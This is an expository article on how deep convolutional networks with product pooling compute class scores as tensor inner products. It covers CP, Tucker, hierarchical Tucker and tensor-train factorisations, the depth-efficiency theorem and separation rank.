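# Deep network classifiers as tensor decompositions: global interpretation through tensor inner products

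## Class scores as tensor inner products: the background

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most trained classifiers compute a class score s_c(x) for each class c and input x, then predict the class with the highest score, written argmax_c s_c(x). *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions* (2016) uses this rule for convolutional networks, the standard deep networks for images.

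The simplest case is the linear classifier. Each class c has a weight vector w_c, with one weight per input entry, and a constant b_c. Its score is s_c(x) = ⟨w_c, x⟩ + b_c, the inner product of the weights and the input plus the constant. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, w_c has 784 entries and can itself be displayed as an image. Brightening a pixel raises the score where w_c is positive and lowers it where w_c is negative, by an amount that does not depend on the other pixels. The choice between two classes a and b depends only on w_a − w_b and b_a − b_b. These 785 numbers per class describe what the classifier does on every possible input.

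A deep network has no such vector. It passes the input through several layers with nonlinear operations, so the effect of one pixel on a score generally depends on the other pixels. For some deep networks, though, the score is still exactly an inner product, but between two tensors, which are arrays with any number of indices. The weights determine one of them, the class tensor. The other, the input tensor, holds products of the input's entries or of features of its parts. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (2015) describes a family of classifiers this way, with one coefficient tensor per class in place of the weight vector. The layers of the network amount to a compact factorisation of those tensors. Even when the formula is correct, a class tensor may not be as useful to a reader as the weight vector of a linear classifier.

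### Tensors and their products

The order of a tensor is the number of its indices, and each index is called a mode. A vector has order one and a matrix has order two. A colour video has order four, with modes for height, width, colour channel and time.

The tensor inner product of two tensors S and T of the same shape is the sum of the products of their matching entries:

⟨S, T⟩ = Σ S(i₁, …, iₙ) T(i₁, …, iₙ), with the sum over all values of all n indices.

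For n = 1, the tensor inner product is the ordinary inner product of two vectors. The outer product a ⊗ b of two vectors is the matrix with entries a(i)b(j), and the outer product of n vectors is the order-n tensor whose entries are all the products of one entry from each vector. Any tensor of this form is a rank-one tensor. For example, the matrix x ⊗ x contains the products of all pairs of entries of x.

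Rakhshan and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tensor Cookbook*, prove an identity that matters a great deal for cost:

⟨a₁ ⊗ … ⊗ aₙ, b₁ ⊗ … ⊗ bₙ⟩ = ⟨a₁, b₁⟩ × … × ⟨aₙ, bₙ⟩.

If each vector has d entries, the left side is a sum of dⁿ products, while the right side needs only n ordinary inner products. Writing a class tensor as a sum of a few rank-one tensors therefore lets us compute the score without building the class tensor.

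Matricisation rearranges a tensor as a matrix by putting some modes on the rows and the rest on the columns. The rank of the matrix can depend heavily on the grouping. For example, suppose a 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 tensor has T(i, j, k, l) = 1 if i = j and k = l, and 0 otherwise. Putting i and j on the rows gives a 4 × 4 matrix of rank 1, while putting i and k on the rows gives the identity matrix, which has rank 4. So a tensor has no single rank in the way a matrix does, and different factorisations use different notions of rank.

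### Four ways to factorise a tensor

Each of the four standard formats replaces one large tensor with several small ones. The formulas below are for tensors of order four, and Σ runs over every index that does not appear on the left-hand side.

The CP decomposition is a sum of R rank-one tensors:

T(i, j, k, l) = Σ A(i, r) B(j, r) C(k, r) D(l, r).

The smallest R for which this works is the CP rank. Computing it is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. According to *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning*, the CP rank of a generic tensor is exponential in its order. A class tensor with a short CP decomposition is therefore unusual.

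The Tucker decomposition has a matrix for each mode and a small core tensor G that mixes them:

T(i, j, k, l) = Σ G(p, q, r, s) A(i, p) B(j, q) C(k, r) D(l, s).

CP is the special case of Tucker in which G is zero off its diagonal. Tucker ranks are far easier to find than CP ranks because they equal the ranks of the matricisations that put a single mode on the rows, which ordinary matrix methods can compute. However, the core still has one index per mode, so its size grows exponentially with the order. *Interpretable Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines with Automatic Rank and Feature Selection* (2025) excludes Tucker for high-dimensional data partly for this reason.

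The hierarchical Tucker decomposition breaks the core up along a tree. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, write it out for four modes, in effect as

T(i, j, k, l) = Σ H(u, v) × [Σ G₁(u, p, q) A(i, p) B(j, q)] × [Σ G₂(v, r, s) C(k, r) D(l, s)].

The first bracket merges modes one and two, the second modes three and four, and H merges the two pairs. *Tensor Networks Meet Neural Networks* (2023) treats the choice of which modes merge first as the defining choice of the format, because two models with the same rank bound but different trees allocate their capacity differently.

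The tensor train, which physicists know as the matrix product state, is a chain:

T(i, j, k, l) = Σ A(i, p) B(p, j, q) C(q, k, r) D(r, l).

The tensor train is close to a hierarchical Tucker decomposition whose tree splits off one mode at a time. According to *A literature survey of low-rank tensor approximation techniques* (2013), such a tree gives a variant of the tensor train with extra basis matrices, which can save storage when the modes are large.

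The table gives the number of entries each format stores for a tensor with n modes of size d, with all ranks equal to R. The CP and Tucker counts come from Rakhshan and Rabusseau. The hierarchical Tucker count, an upper bound, follows *An Efficient Randomized Hierarchical Tucker Decomposition* (2026), and the tensor-train count follows *Tensorial Neural Networks* (2018). The last column gives the counts for one example.

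| Format | Entries | n = 8, d = 10, R = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full tensor | dⁿ | 100,000,000 |
| CP | ndR | 400 |
| Tucker | Rⁿ + ndR | 391,025 |
| Hierarchical Tucker | at most ndR + (n − 1)R³ | 1,275 |
| Tensor train | 2dR + (n − 2)dR² | 1,600 |

The same R allows different tensors in different formats, so the table does not rank the formats. Borsoi and colleagues report that almost every tensor with tensor-train or hierarchical Tucker ranks bounded by r has a CP rank of at least r to the power n/2. For the values in the table, that is 5⁴ = 625 terms, so a tensor that takes 1,600 numbers as a tensor train would typically take at least 50,000 in CP form.

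### Reading a tensor network diagram

Formulas with this many indices are hard to follow, and people who work with them usually draw a graph instead. Each small tensor is a node, and each of its indices is a line. A line between two nodes stands for a sum over an index that they share; the number of values that index can take is the bond dimension. A line with a loose end is an index of the whole tensor, so the number of loose ends is the order. The tensor train above looks like this:

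```
A --p-- B --q-- C --r-- D
|       |       |       |
i       j       k       l
```

The diagram has four loose ends, so it represents a tensor of order four. Attaching an input vector to each loose end leaves a diagram with no loose ends, which represents a single number. If T is a class tensor, that number is the class score. In the same notation, Tucker is drawn as a star around its core and hierarchical Tucker as a tree. CP needs one extra symbol, a black dot for the copy tensor, whose entries are 1 where all its indices are equal and 0 elsewhere. The dot forces all the factors to use the same value of r. A diagram's meaning depends only on how its nodes are connected, so they can be placed anywhere on the page.

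A diagram also gives bounds on ranks. Rakhshan and Rabusseau show that if cutting a set of lines disconnects two groups of loose ends from each other, the matricisation with one group on the rows and the other on the columns has rank at most the product of the bond dimensions of the cut lines. In the chain above, a cut between B and C crosses one line, so the matricisation with i and j on the rows has rank at most R.

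The diagram does not specify the order in which to carry out the sums, and the number of steps can depend enormously on that order. For two tensor trains of the same shape, working along the chain gives their inner product in a number of steps proportional to ndR³, while expanding both into full tensors first would take on the order of dⁿ steps. Finding the best order for an arbitrary network is also NP-hard, though a good order is easy to see for chains and trees.

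### Two pixels

The smallest useful example is an image with two pixels, x = (x₁, x₂), each equal to +1 or −1. The class is "same" if the pixels are equal and "different" otherwise.

No linear classifier gets all four images right. With two classes, the argmax depends only on the difference between the two linear scores, which is also linear, say f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. This difference must be positive at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Adding those two values cancels the weights and leaves 2b, so b must be positive. The difference must also be negative at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and adding these values gives 2b again, so b must be negative.

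The product x₁x₂ does separate the classes, since it is +1 when the pixels agree and −1 when they differ. It is also a tensor inner product. The input tensor is

x ⊗ x = [[x₁², x₁x₂], [x₁x₂, x₂²]],

and with the class tensor W = ½[[0, 1], [1, 0]] the inner product is

⟨W, x ⊗ x⟩ = ½x₁x₂ + ½x₁x₂ = x₁x₂.

If the class "different" gets the tensor −W, its score is −x₁x₂, and the argmax rule classifies all four images correctly. W now has the role that the weight vector had in the linear case. Its diagonal is zero, so the pixels contribute to the score only through their product. Its eigenvectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1), lie along the agreeing and the disagreeing images, respectively. The formula also holds for all real inputs. For example, at (0.5, −2) the score x₁x₂ is −1.

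The four images alone do not determine W, however. In all of them x₁² and x₂² equal 1, so adding any number a to the first diagonal entry and subtracting it from the second leaves the four scores unchanged. At (0.5, −2), the same adjustment changes the score by −3.75a. Two class tensors can therefore give the same scores on all the data and still describe different functions, which matters when a tensor comes from a network trained on only a narrow range of inputs.

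A second ambiguity is harmless. The matrix [[0, 1], [0, 0]] also gives the score x₁x₂, and so does [[0, 5], [−4, 0]]. In general ⟨W, x ⊗ x⟩ = xᵀWx, and swapping the two copies of x shows that xᵀWx = xᵀWᵀx. W is the sum of its symmetric part ½(W + Wᵀ) and its antisymmetric part ½(W − Wᵀ). The antisymmetric part contributes ½(xᵀWx − xᵀWᵀx) = 0 for every x, so only the symmetric part affects the score. All three matrices have the symmetric part ½[[0, 1], [1, 0]], and no other symmetric matrix gives x₁x₂ on all real inputs. This makes it the natural one to report, although the symmetric matrix is not always the most compact. Here it has rank 2, while [[0, 1], [0, 0]] has rank 1 and corresponds to a network with a single unit that multiplies the two pixels. For higher orders, the symmetric part is the average of the tensor over all rearrangements of its modes. None of this applies when the modes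 carry different vectors, such as different patches of an image, because swapping two modes changes the input tensor.

So far the score contains only products of exactly two input entries. Rakhshan and Rabusseau describe a simple way to add lower terms, which is to append a constant 1 to the input. With x̃ = (x₁, x₂, 1), the matrix x̃ ⊗ x̃ contains x₁ and x₂ themselves (each multiplied by 1) and the number 1, alongside the products. For example, the symmetric class tensor

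⅛[[0, 1, 1], [1, 0, 1], [1, 1, 2]]

gives the score ¼(x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂ + 1), which is 1 when both pixels are +1 and 0 for the other three images. The last row and column hold the linear terms and the corner holds the constant. With n copies of x̃ in place of two, one tensor covers every polynomial in x of degree up to n. This is how the constants that networks add in each layer, their biases, fit into the same formula.

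### What an exact formula leaves open

W is a global interpretation of the two-pixel classifier because it describes what the classifier computes on all inputs. Much work on explaining networks is local, meaning that it explains one prediction at a time. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), for example, breaks a classification score down over the input variables. For a linear classifier, local and global interpretations differ little, since the gradient of the score (its rate of change with each pixel) is w_c everywhere. For the two-pixel classifier, the gradient is (W + Wᵀ)x = (x₂, x₁), which depends on the input. Increasing the first pixel raises the score at (1, 1) but lowers it at (1, −1), so an explanation that is correct at one of these inputs doesn't describe the classifier as a whole.

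A description can also be exact or approximate, regardless of whether it is local or global. The linear approximation to x₁x₂ around (1, 1), x₁ + x₂ − 1, is local and approximate. It is accurate near that point but gives −3 at (−1, −1), where the true score is +1. A formula whose coefficients must be recomputed for each input can be exact but is still local. A decomposition without its small terms is global but approximate. The resulting error in a score is at most the norm of the error in the class tensor (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) times the norm of the input tensor. For n copies of x, the norm of the input tensor is ‖x‖ⁿ. With 784 pixels of ±1 and n = 4, it is 28⁴, about 615,000, so a small error in the class tensor does not guarantee small errors in the scores. One has to check the errors on actual inputs, or show that the gap between the two highest scores is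 more than twice the bound.

The size of a class tensor is a more basic obstacle. For n copies of an input with d entries, the tensor has dⁿ entries. Two pixels and two copies give four numbers, which are easy to read. For 784 pixels and four copies, there are about 378 billion, and symmetry reduces that only to about 16 billion distinct ones. The entries are exact and cover every input, but they are useless as an explanation because there are too many to read.

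Factorising the tensor reduces the count, but a low count is not enough to make a description interpretable. The network's own weights already describe its computation compactly and exactly, yet people find them hard to read. A useful factorisation needs parts that are meaningful on their own. Those parts should also be determined by the function rather than by an arbitrary choice among equivalent factorisations. CP can often guarantee this, but the other three formats cannot without further conditions.

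## Networks with product pooling as factorisations of the class tensors

If a network combines its inputs only through weighted sums and products, its layers can be an exact factorisation of its class tensors. Nadav Cohen, Or Sharir and Amnon Shashua designed a family of image classifiers with this property in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning*. Their networks keep the main structure of a convolutional network but pool by multiplying numbers instead of taking their maximum or average. One can write down every class tensor of these networks, match each weight to a term in it, and prove how many units a shallow network needs to reproduce a deep one's scores.

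### From image patches to class tensors

The construction cuts an image X into N patches x₁, …, x_N, which may overlap. The first layer applies the same M functions f₁, …, f_M to every patch, and each returns one number. A function can be, for example, a Gaussian bump centred on a typical patch or an artificial neuron (a linear function of the patch followed by a fixed nonlinearity). Patch i becomes a feature vector f(x_i) with M entries, and the later layers depend on the image only through these N × M numbers.

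The score of class y is

s_y(X) = Σ A^y(d₁, …, d_N) f_{d₁}(x₁) × … × f_{d_N}(x_N) = ⟨A^y, f(x₁) ⊗ … ⊗ f(x_N)⟩,

with the sum over all choices of one feature per patch. The class tensor A^y has order N and M^N entries, and each entry is the weight of one product. The network predicts

argmax_y ⟨A^y, f(x₁) ⊗ … ⊗ f(x_N)⟩.

The choice between two classes a and b depends only on A^a − A^b, just as it depends only on w_a − w_b in a linear classifier, so adding the same tensor to every class tensor changes the scores but not the predictions.

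To see what the entries mean, suppose an idealised case where every patch matches one of M templates, and feature d is 1 on template d and 0 on the others. An image that shows templates c₁, …, c_N then has an input tensor with a single 1, and its score is the entry A^y(c₁, …, c_N). The class tensor is a table of the scores of every possible arrangement of templates. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* uses a similar picture to argue that about 100 features are enough for natural images. The argument relies on Zoran and Weiss's finding that a mixture of 64 Gaussians describes natural image patches of 2 × 2 to 16 × 16 pixels well. Real patches fit a short list of templates only approximately, as the paper acknowledges. Even with 100 features and only 16 patches, the table has 10³² entries per class.

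The class tensor is better determined here than in the two-pixel example, where several matrices gave the same score because both modes carried the same vector. Here each mode carries a different patch, so different class tensors give different score functions if the features are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The tensor's entries still depend on the choice of features, because replacing the features with M independent combinations of them changes the tensor but not the classifier. Every product contains a feature from every patch, so a score can be unaffected by a patch only if some combination of the features is constant.

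### One hidden layer gives a CP decomposition

The simplest way to avoid storing M^N numbers per class is to build all the class tensors from the same Z rank-one tensors:

A^y = Σ_z c^y(z) a^{1,z} ⊗ a^{2,z} ⊗ … ⊗ a^{N,z}.

Each vector a^{i,z} has M entries. All classes share these vectors and differ only in the weights c^y(z). Since the inner product of two rank-one tensors is a product of ordinary inner products, the score becomes

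s_y(X) = Σ_z c^y(z) × ⟨a^{1,z}, f(x₁)⟩ × … × ⟨a^{N,z}, f(x_N)⟩.

This formula describes a network with one hidden layer. At each patch i, a linear map takes the M features to Z numbers, one for each channel z. This map is called a 1 × 1 convolution because it combines only the numbers at one position. For each channel, the network then multiplies the numbers from all N positions. This step is called global product pooling, where "pooling" means replacing the numbers from several positions with a single number, and "global" means doing so over the whole image. Finally, the output layer takes a weighted sum of the Z products, with weights c^y(z) for class y. A network with linear maps and product pooling but no other nonlinearity after the feature layer is called a convolutional arithmetic circuit.

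Each channel is a pattern for the whole image. If any patch gives a factor near zero, the product is also near zero, so the channel works somewhat like a logical "and" over all patches. The network has NMZ + YZ weights for Y classes, not counting any in the feature functions. With Z = M^N channels it can represent any set of class tensors, but the factorisation would then no longer save any weights.

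### Pooling in pairs gives a hierarchical Tucker decomposition

A deep network of this family multiplies only two neighbouring positions at a time and puts a new linear map between one multiplication and the next. With four patches, there are two rounds of pooling. Let the first linear map have r₀ channels, indexed by α, and the second r₁ channels, indexed by γ. The class tensor is then built in three lines:

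Φ^{1,γ} = Σ_α b^{1,γ}(α) a^{1,α} ⊗ a^{2,α}

Φ^{2,γ} = Σ_α b^{2,γ}(α) a^{3,α} ⊗ a^{4,α}

A^y = Σ_γ c^y(γ) Φ^{1,γ} ⊗ Φ^{2,γ}.

The matrices Φ^{1,γ} cover patches one and two, and the matrices Φ^{2,γ} cover patches three and four. The last line combines them into tensors of order four. The table matches these lines to the network.

| Layer | What it computes | Weights | Term in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
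| Features | f(x_i) for each patch i | those inside f₁, …, f_M | the input tensor |
| First 1 × 1 convolution | p_i(α) = ⟨a^{i,α}, f(x_i)⟩ | 4Mr₀ | the vectors a^{i,α} |
| First pooling | p₁(α)p₂(α) and p₃(α)p₄(α) | none | a^{1,α} ⊗ a^{2,α} and a^{3,α} ⊗ a^{4,α} |
| Second 1 × 1 convolution | q₁(γ) = Σ_α b^{1,γ}(α)p₁(α)p₂(α), and q₂(γ) likewise | 2r₀r₁ | the sums that give Φ^{1,γ} and Φ^{2,γ} |
| Second pooling | q₁(γ)q₂(γ) | none | Φ^{1,γ} ⊗ Φ^{2,γ} |
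| Output | s_y = Σ_γ c^y(γ)q₁(γ)q₂(γ) | Yr₁ | the sum that gives A^y |

The identity for rank-one tensors gives ⟨Φ^{1,γ}, f(x₁) ⊗ f(x₂)⟩ = q₁(γ) and the corresponding equality for the other pair, so the inner product of A^y with the input tensor is the network's output.

This is the hierarchical Tucker format for four modes, restricted so that the small tensors that merge two modes are zero off their diagonals. In the general format, these tensors can combine any channel of the first mode with any channel of the second, but product pooling multiplies only numbers from the same channel. *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) gives the same match for networks of this kind and notes that the factorisation's weight matrices are equal to the network's learnable weights. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024)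 draws CP as a tree with every leaf attached directly to the root, and the hierarchical format as a deeper tree with a small CP-like factorisation at each branching point.

If the number of patches N is a power of two, the network has log₂ N rounds of pooling, and a channel after round l corresponds to a tensor of order 2^l. Changing the tree over the patches changes the pooling windows. If all layers have r channels, the network has NMr + (N − 2)r² + Yr weights. For N = 16 patches, Y = 10 classes and M = r = 100, 301,000 weights represent ten tensors with 10³² entries each.

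A deep network can always reproduce a shallow one with Z channels. It has the same vectors a^{i,z} and output weights as the shallow network, Z channels throughout, and the identity for every linear map in between. This adds about NZ² weights. Replacing a deep network with a shallow one, however, can require vastly more weights.

### A pattern that needs M² shallow channels

Consider a class tensor for four patches with

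A(d₁, d₂, d₃, d₄) = δ(d₁, d₂) δ(d₃, d₄),

where δ(i, j) is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. In the template picture, the score is 1 if patches one and two show the same template and patches three and four also show the same template, and 0 in every other case. For general features it is ⟨f(x₁), f(x₂)⟩ × ⟨f(x₃), f(x₄)⟩.

The deep network computes this score with r₀ = M and r₁ = 1. Its first linear map passes the features through unchanged, its second adds up the M products for each pair, and the last pooling step multiplies the two sums. For M = 100 and one class, it has 40,201 weights, most of them zero.

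Arranging A as a matrix with (d₁, d₃) on the rows and (d₂, d₄) on the columns gives the M² × M² identity matrix, as in the 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 example of matricisation, and this has rank M². The same arrangement turns a rank-one tensor a ⊗ b ⊗ c ⊗ d into a rank-one matrix, the outer product of a ⊗ c and b ⊗ d, each written as a vector. A sum of Z rank-one tensors therefore gives a matrix of rank at most Z, so a shallow network with class tensor A must have at least M² channels.

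M² channels are enough, since each combination of a template for the first pair and a template for the second can have its own channel. For M = 100, that makes 10,000 channels and about four million weights, a hundred times as many as in the deep network.

Any grouping of the modes gives a valid lower bound on the CP rank, but putting (d₁, d₂) on the rows would give a bound of only 1.

With N patches in N/2 neighbouring pairs, the product of all the δ terms gives an identity matrix of size M^(N/2). For 16 patches and M = 100, a shallow network needs 10¹⁶ channels, while the deep network needs about 161,000 weights.

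### The depth theorem

The main theorem of *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* is that, for all settings of the deep network's weights except a set of measure zero, the class tensor has CP rank at least r^(N/2), where r is the smaller of r₀ and M. A shallow network therefore needs at least that many channels to reproduce the score.

A set of measure zero has no volume, like a line in a plane. Weights drawn at random from any continuous distribution have probability zero of landing in the set.

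The pair tensor leads to a short proof. Arranging the class tensor with its odd modes on the rows and its even modes on the columns gives a matrix whose determinant is a polynomial in the network's weights. If r₀ is at least M, some weights produce the pair tensor, for which the matrix is the identity and the determinant is 1. The polynomial is therefore not zero everywhere, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. For all other weights the matrix has full rank M^(N/2), and the CP rank is at least as large. If r₀ is smaller than M, the same argument works with r₀ of the templates and a corresponding block of the matrix.

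The paper's own proof tracks the rank layer by layer, which makes its growth easier to see. After the first round of pooling, a typical channel corresponds to a matrix of rank r. When the next round joins two blocks, the matricisation of the result is the Kronecker product of the two smaller matrices, in which each entry of the first multiplies a full copy of the second. Its rank is the product of their ranks. Adding several channels does not reduce the rank for typical weights, so the rank grows from r to r², then r⁴, and reaches r^(N/2) at the output.

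The bound is also tight when r₀ is at most M. Multiplying out all the sums in the deep formula leaves one free index α for each pair of patches, which gives at most r₀^(N/2) rank-one terms. So for nearly all weights, no list of whole-image patterns is shorter than the one this expansion produces.

A generalisation in the paper's appendix bounds the number of channels needed when only some of the layers are removed. A truncated network pools in pairs until its last hidden layer, which pools everything left at once. In an example with 16 patches, the deep network has four hidden layers and at least 10 channels and 10 features. For nearly all weights of this network, a network with three hidden layers needs at least 100 channels in its last hidden layer to match it. Removing each further layer squares this bound, to 10,000 channels with two hidden layers and 100 million with one.

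### What the theorem leaves out

"All but a negligible set" refers to volume in the space of weights and need not describe the networks that training produces. Every deep copy of a small shallow network lies in the negligible set. A small random change to the copy's weights will almost certainly move it out of the set and raise the CP rank to r^(N/2). The rank can rise this much while the scores hardly change, because rank counts every component equally, whatever its size.

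The paper extends the result from exact equality to approximation. For nearly all weights of the deep network, no sequence of shallow networks with fewer than r^(N/2) channels can get arbitrarily close to its score function. The proof gives no lower bound on the size of the remaining error, so a much smaller shallow network might still be accurate enough for practical use.

The theorem also concerns scores, whereas a classifier's predictions depend only on which score is highest. The pair tensor shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the task is to decide whether both pairs match, again with each patch showing exactly one template, and number the templates from 1 to M. The score

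½ − (d₁ − d₂)² − (d₃ − d₄)²

is positive if both pairs match and negative otherwise. Multiplied out, it has only six rank-one terms: ½ − d₁², 2d₁d₂, −d₂², −d₃², 2d₃d₄ and −d₄². A shallow network with six channels, which gives the other class a score of 0, therefore classifies every arrangement of templates correctly. Reproducing the original 0-or-1 score takes 10,000 channels when M = 100. With N patches, 3N/2 channels are enough for the decision, against M^(N/2) for the score. On images between the templates, the two networks may disagree.

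### Weight sharing

So far the linear maps could have different weights at different positions. A true convolution uses the same weights everywhere, because a pattern usually means the same thing wherever it appears in an image.

In the shallow network, sharing makes the vectors a^{1,z}, …, a^{N,z} equal. Every class tensor is then symmetric, so shuffling the feature vectors of the patches leaves every score unchanged, however many channels the network has. For example, an image of a face gets the same scores as its patches in a random order.

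Sharing limits the deep network less than the shallow one. The pair tensor uses the same weights at every position, so a deep network with sharing can still represent it. This tensor gives the arrangement (1, 1, 2, 2) a score of 1 and (1, 2, 1, 2) a score of 0, although both contain the same templates. For the same reason, the proof of the depth theorem still works when the deep network shares its weights, even if the shallow network doesn't have to.

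*On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* concludes that deep networks with sharing can model location, but this is true only up to certain swaps. If the weights are shared, the two blocks multiplied at any pooling step have gone through identical maps, so exchanging them does not change the product. With four patches, 8 of the 24 possible orderings always give the same scores. If the last pooling step joins the left half of the image to the right half, exchanging the halves does not change the network's scores. Ordinary convolutional networks avoid this symmetry by using larger windows, with separate weights for the left and right neighbours of a position.

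### The factorisation as an explanation

The class tensor describes a trained network of this family exactly and globally, and each channel corresponds to a tensor over a specific block of patches. In the shallow network, one can inspect a channel as N vectors of M entries each. In the deep network, a channel after the first round of pooling is an M × M matrix, which one can still display, but after the third round it is a tensor with M⁸ entries.

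A channel of the deep network may also be partly arbitrary. With four patches, a single class, and two channels in the second layer with output weights of 1, the class tensor is A = Φ^{1,1} ⊗ Φ^{2,1} + Φ^{1,2} ⊗ Φ^{2,2}. Replacing the two channels for each pair of patches with their sum and their difference, both divided by √2, leaves A unchanged because the cross terms cancel. The new network computes the same score with different channels, so one cannot treat either set as the true parts of the function. Several classes with different output weights can remove some of this freedom, because all the classes must share the same channels.

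CP often avoids this ambiguity. Borsoi and colleagues list it as unique under mild conditions, apart from the order and scaling of its terms. The shallow form therefore tends to have well-determined parts, but it may need an extremely large number of them. The deep form is compact, although its parts are less well determined.

The depth theorem also does not show that deep networks can represent the functions that real tasks require. Cohen, Sharir and colleagues (2017) separate this question from efficiency in *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions*. They call a deep architecture completely efficient if nearly all of its functions would require a shallow network of impractical size. But any practical network can represent only a tiny fraction of all functions, and efficiency does not guarantee that this fraction includes useful ones. Whether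 it does depends partly on which patches the network can relate to each other, which the ranks of other matricisations measure.

### Product pooling in practice

Few practical networks use product pooling, partly for numerical reasons. A product of 1,024 factors of ½ is 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and factors above 1 can just as easily make the product overflow. The usual remedy is to store logarithms, which turns products into sums.

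Logarithms require non-negative numbers. Gaussian features are never negative, and neither are the outputs of many common neurons. Adding the same constant to all entries of the class tensors can make them non-negative too, and it raises the scores of all classes equally, so the predicted class stays the same. But a non-negative factorisation sometimes needs more terms than an unrestricted one.

In this logarithmic form, convolutional arithmetic circuits become a type of SimNet, an architecture that Cohen, Sharir and Shashua (2015), in *Deep SimNets*, developed for small and fast image classifiers. SimNets have two basic operations. The first compares an input with a template, by an inner product or by a weighted distance. The second, called MEX, takes numbers x₁, …, x_n with offsets b₁, …, b_n and returns

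(1/β) log[(1/n) Σ exp(β(x_j + b_j))].

MEX approaches the average of the x_j + b_j as β goes to 0 and their maximum as β goes to infinity. At β = 1, it computes the logarithm of a weighted sum from the logarithms of its terms, up to a constant, so it can implement a linear layer in logarithmic form. Averaging logarithms gives the logarithm of a product, up to a scale factor, so MEX can also implement product pooling.

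The experiments in *Deep SimNets* were encouraging for their time, though the advantage over convolutional networks appeared mainly when the networks were small. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, a two-layer SimNet reached 85.5% accuracy with 64,600 parameters, while a compact convolutional network supplied with the Caffe software reached 81.1% with 145,600. The SimNet also did better on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, with 54.6% against 52.4%, and about equally well on photographs of house numbers. In a comparison of large networks on CIFAR-10, a three-layer SimNet reached 92.18%, within the range of 91.19% to 92.75% for the four convolutional networks listed.

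*On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* cites these results as evidence that its theory applies to a successful architecture, but the exact class tensors above do not describe the networks that achieved them. The two-layer SimNet used maximum pooling between its layers, and the three-layer one used maximum pooling after the first layer and average pooling after the second. Only average pooling corresponds to a product in logarithmic form. Both networks also compared inputs with templates by squared distance in every layer, including the later ones, where an arithmetic circuit would take weighted sums. The accuracies therefore support SimNets only as a broader family.

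The 2025 review by Borsoi and colleagues treats the construction as one of the sum-product networks, a larger class in which every output is the inner product of a coefficient tensor and a rank-one tensor of features. The architecture depends on the format of the coefficient tensor. A tensor train, for example, corresponds to a recurrent network, which reads the input one part at a time. The review cautions against carrying results like the depth theorem over to other architectures, and gives the example of networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The deep convolutional ReLU networks that a small shallow network can reproduce form a set of positive volume, so *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions* finds a weaker advantage of depth for ReLU with maximum pooling than for products.

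## Which parts of an input a network can relate to one another

The depth theorem does not explain what the functions of deep product-pooling networks are useful for. To address this question, Cohen and Shashua (2016), in *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry*, split the patches of an image into two groups and measure how far a score is from being a product of one function of each group. The measure depends heavily on the split, and the order in which a network pools its patches determines which splits can give high values.

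### Separation rank

Let I and J be two groups that together contain every patch exactly once. The separation rank of a score s for the split I|J is the smallest R for which

s(X) = Σ_{r=1}^{R} g_r(patches in I) × h_r(patches in J)

holds for some functions g_r and h_r. At rank 1 the score is a single product. If s were a probability density, rank 1 would mean that the two groups are statistically independent.

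For a network with product pooling and linearly independent features, the separation rank equals the rank of the class tensor's matricisation with the modes of I on the rows and those of J on the columns. A matrix of rank R is a sum of R outer products u_r v_rᵀ. The entries of u_r are the coefficients of a function of the patches in I, and those of v_r are the coefficients of a function of the patches in J, so the score is a sum of R products. No shorter sum exists, even with functions that the network's features can't express. To prove this, Cohen and Shashua take any sum of products g_r h_r that equals the score and project every g_r and h_r onto the functions that the features can express. The features can already express the score, so the projection leaves it unchanged, and it adds no terms to the sum. The coefficients of the projected sum form the matricisation, so its rank R is at most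 the number of terms.

The tensor δ(d₁, d₂) δ(d₃, d₄) from the previous section shows how much the split matters. Its score is ⟨f(x₁), f(x₂)⟩ × ⟨f(x₃), f(x₄)⟩, which is already a single product for the split {1,2}|{3,4}. For {1,3}|{2,4}, each inner product has one patch on either side, and multiplying out gives

Σ_{i,j} [f_i(x₁) f_j(x₃)] × [f_i(x₂) f_j(x₄)].

This sum has M² terms, and no shorter sum exists because the matricisation has rank M². With 100 features, the same score has separation rank 1 for one split and 10,000 for the other. In general, each δ multiplies the rank by M if the split separates its two patches and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so the split {1}|{2,3,4} gives rank M.

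Cohen and Shashua interpret a high separation rank as a strong correlation between the two groups, but a higher rank does not always mean more interaction. Separation rank counts the products that must be summed to form a score, and a single product can already be an interaction. For the partition {1}|{2}, the two-pixel score x₁x₂ has rank 1 even though the effect of each pixel depends entirely on the other, whereas x₁ + x₂ has rank 2 even though each pixel contributes independently.

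Like the CP rank, separation rank describes scores, not decisions. The previous section gave a short score, ½ − (d₁ − d₂)² − (d₃ − d₄)², that produces the same decisions as the δδ score. For the partition {1,3}|{2,4}, the short score has separation rank 4, while the δδ score has separation rank 10,000.

### How pooling favours some splits

Cohen and Shashua analyse a deep network that multiplies four positions at a time. Let S be the number of first-layer pooling windows that contain patches from both groups. For all weights except a set of measure zero, the separation rank is at least r^S, where r is the smaller of the number of features M and the number of channels r₀ in the first hidden layer.

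The upper bound on the rank is calculated from the bottom of the pooling tree to the top. When a pooling step joins four blocks, the rank of the result is at most the number of channels times the product of the four blocks' ranks. A block that lies entirely in one group has rank at most 1, so the rank stays low if the split leaves large blocks whole.

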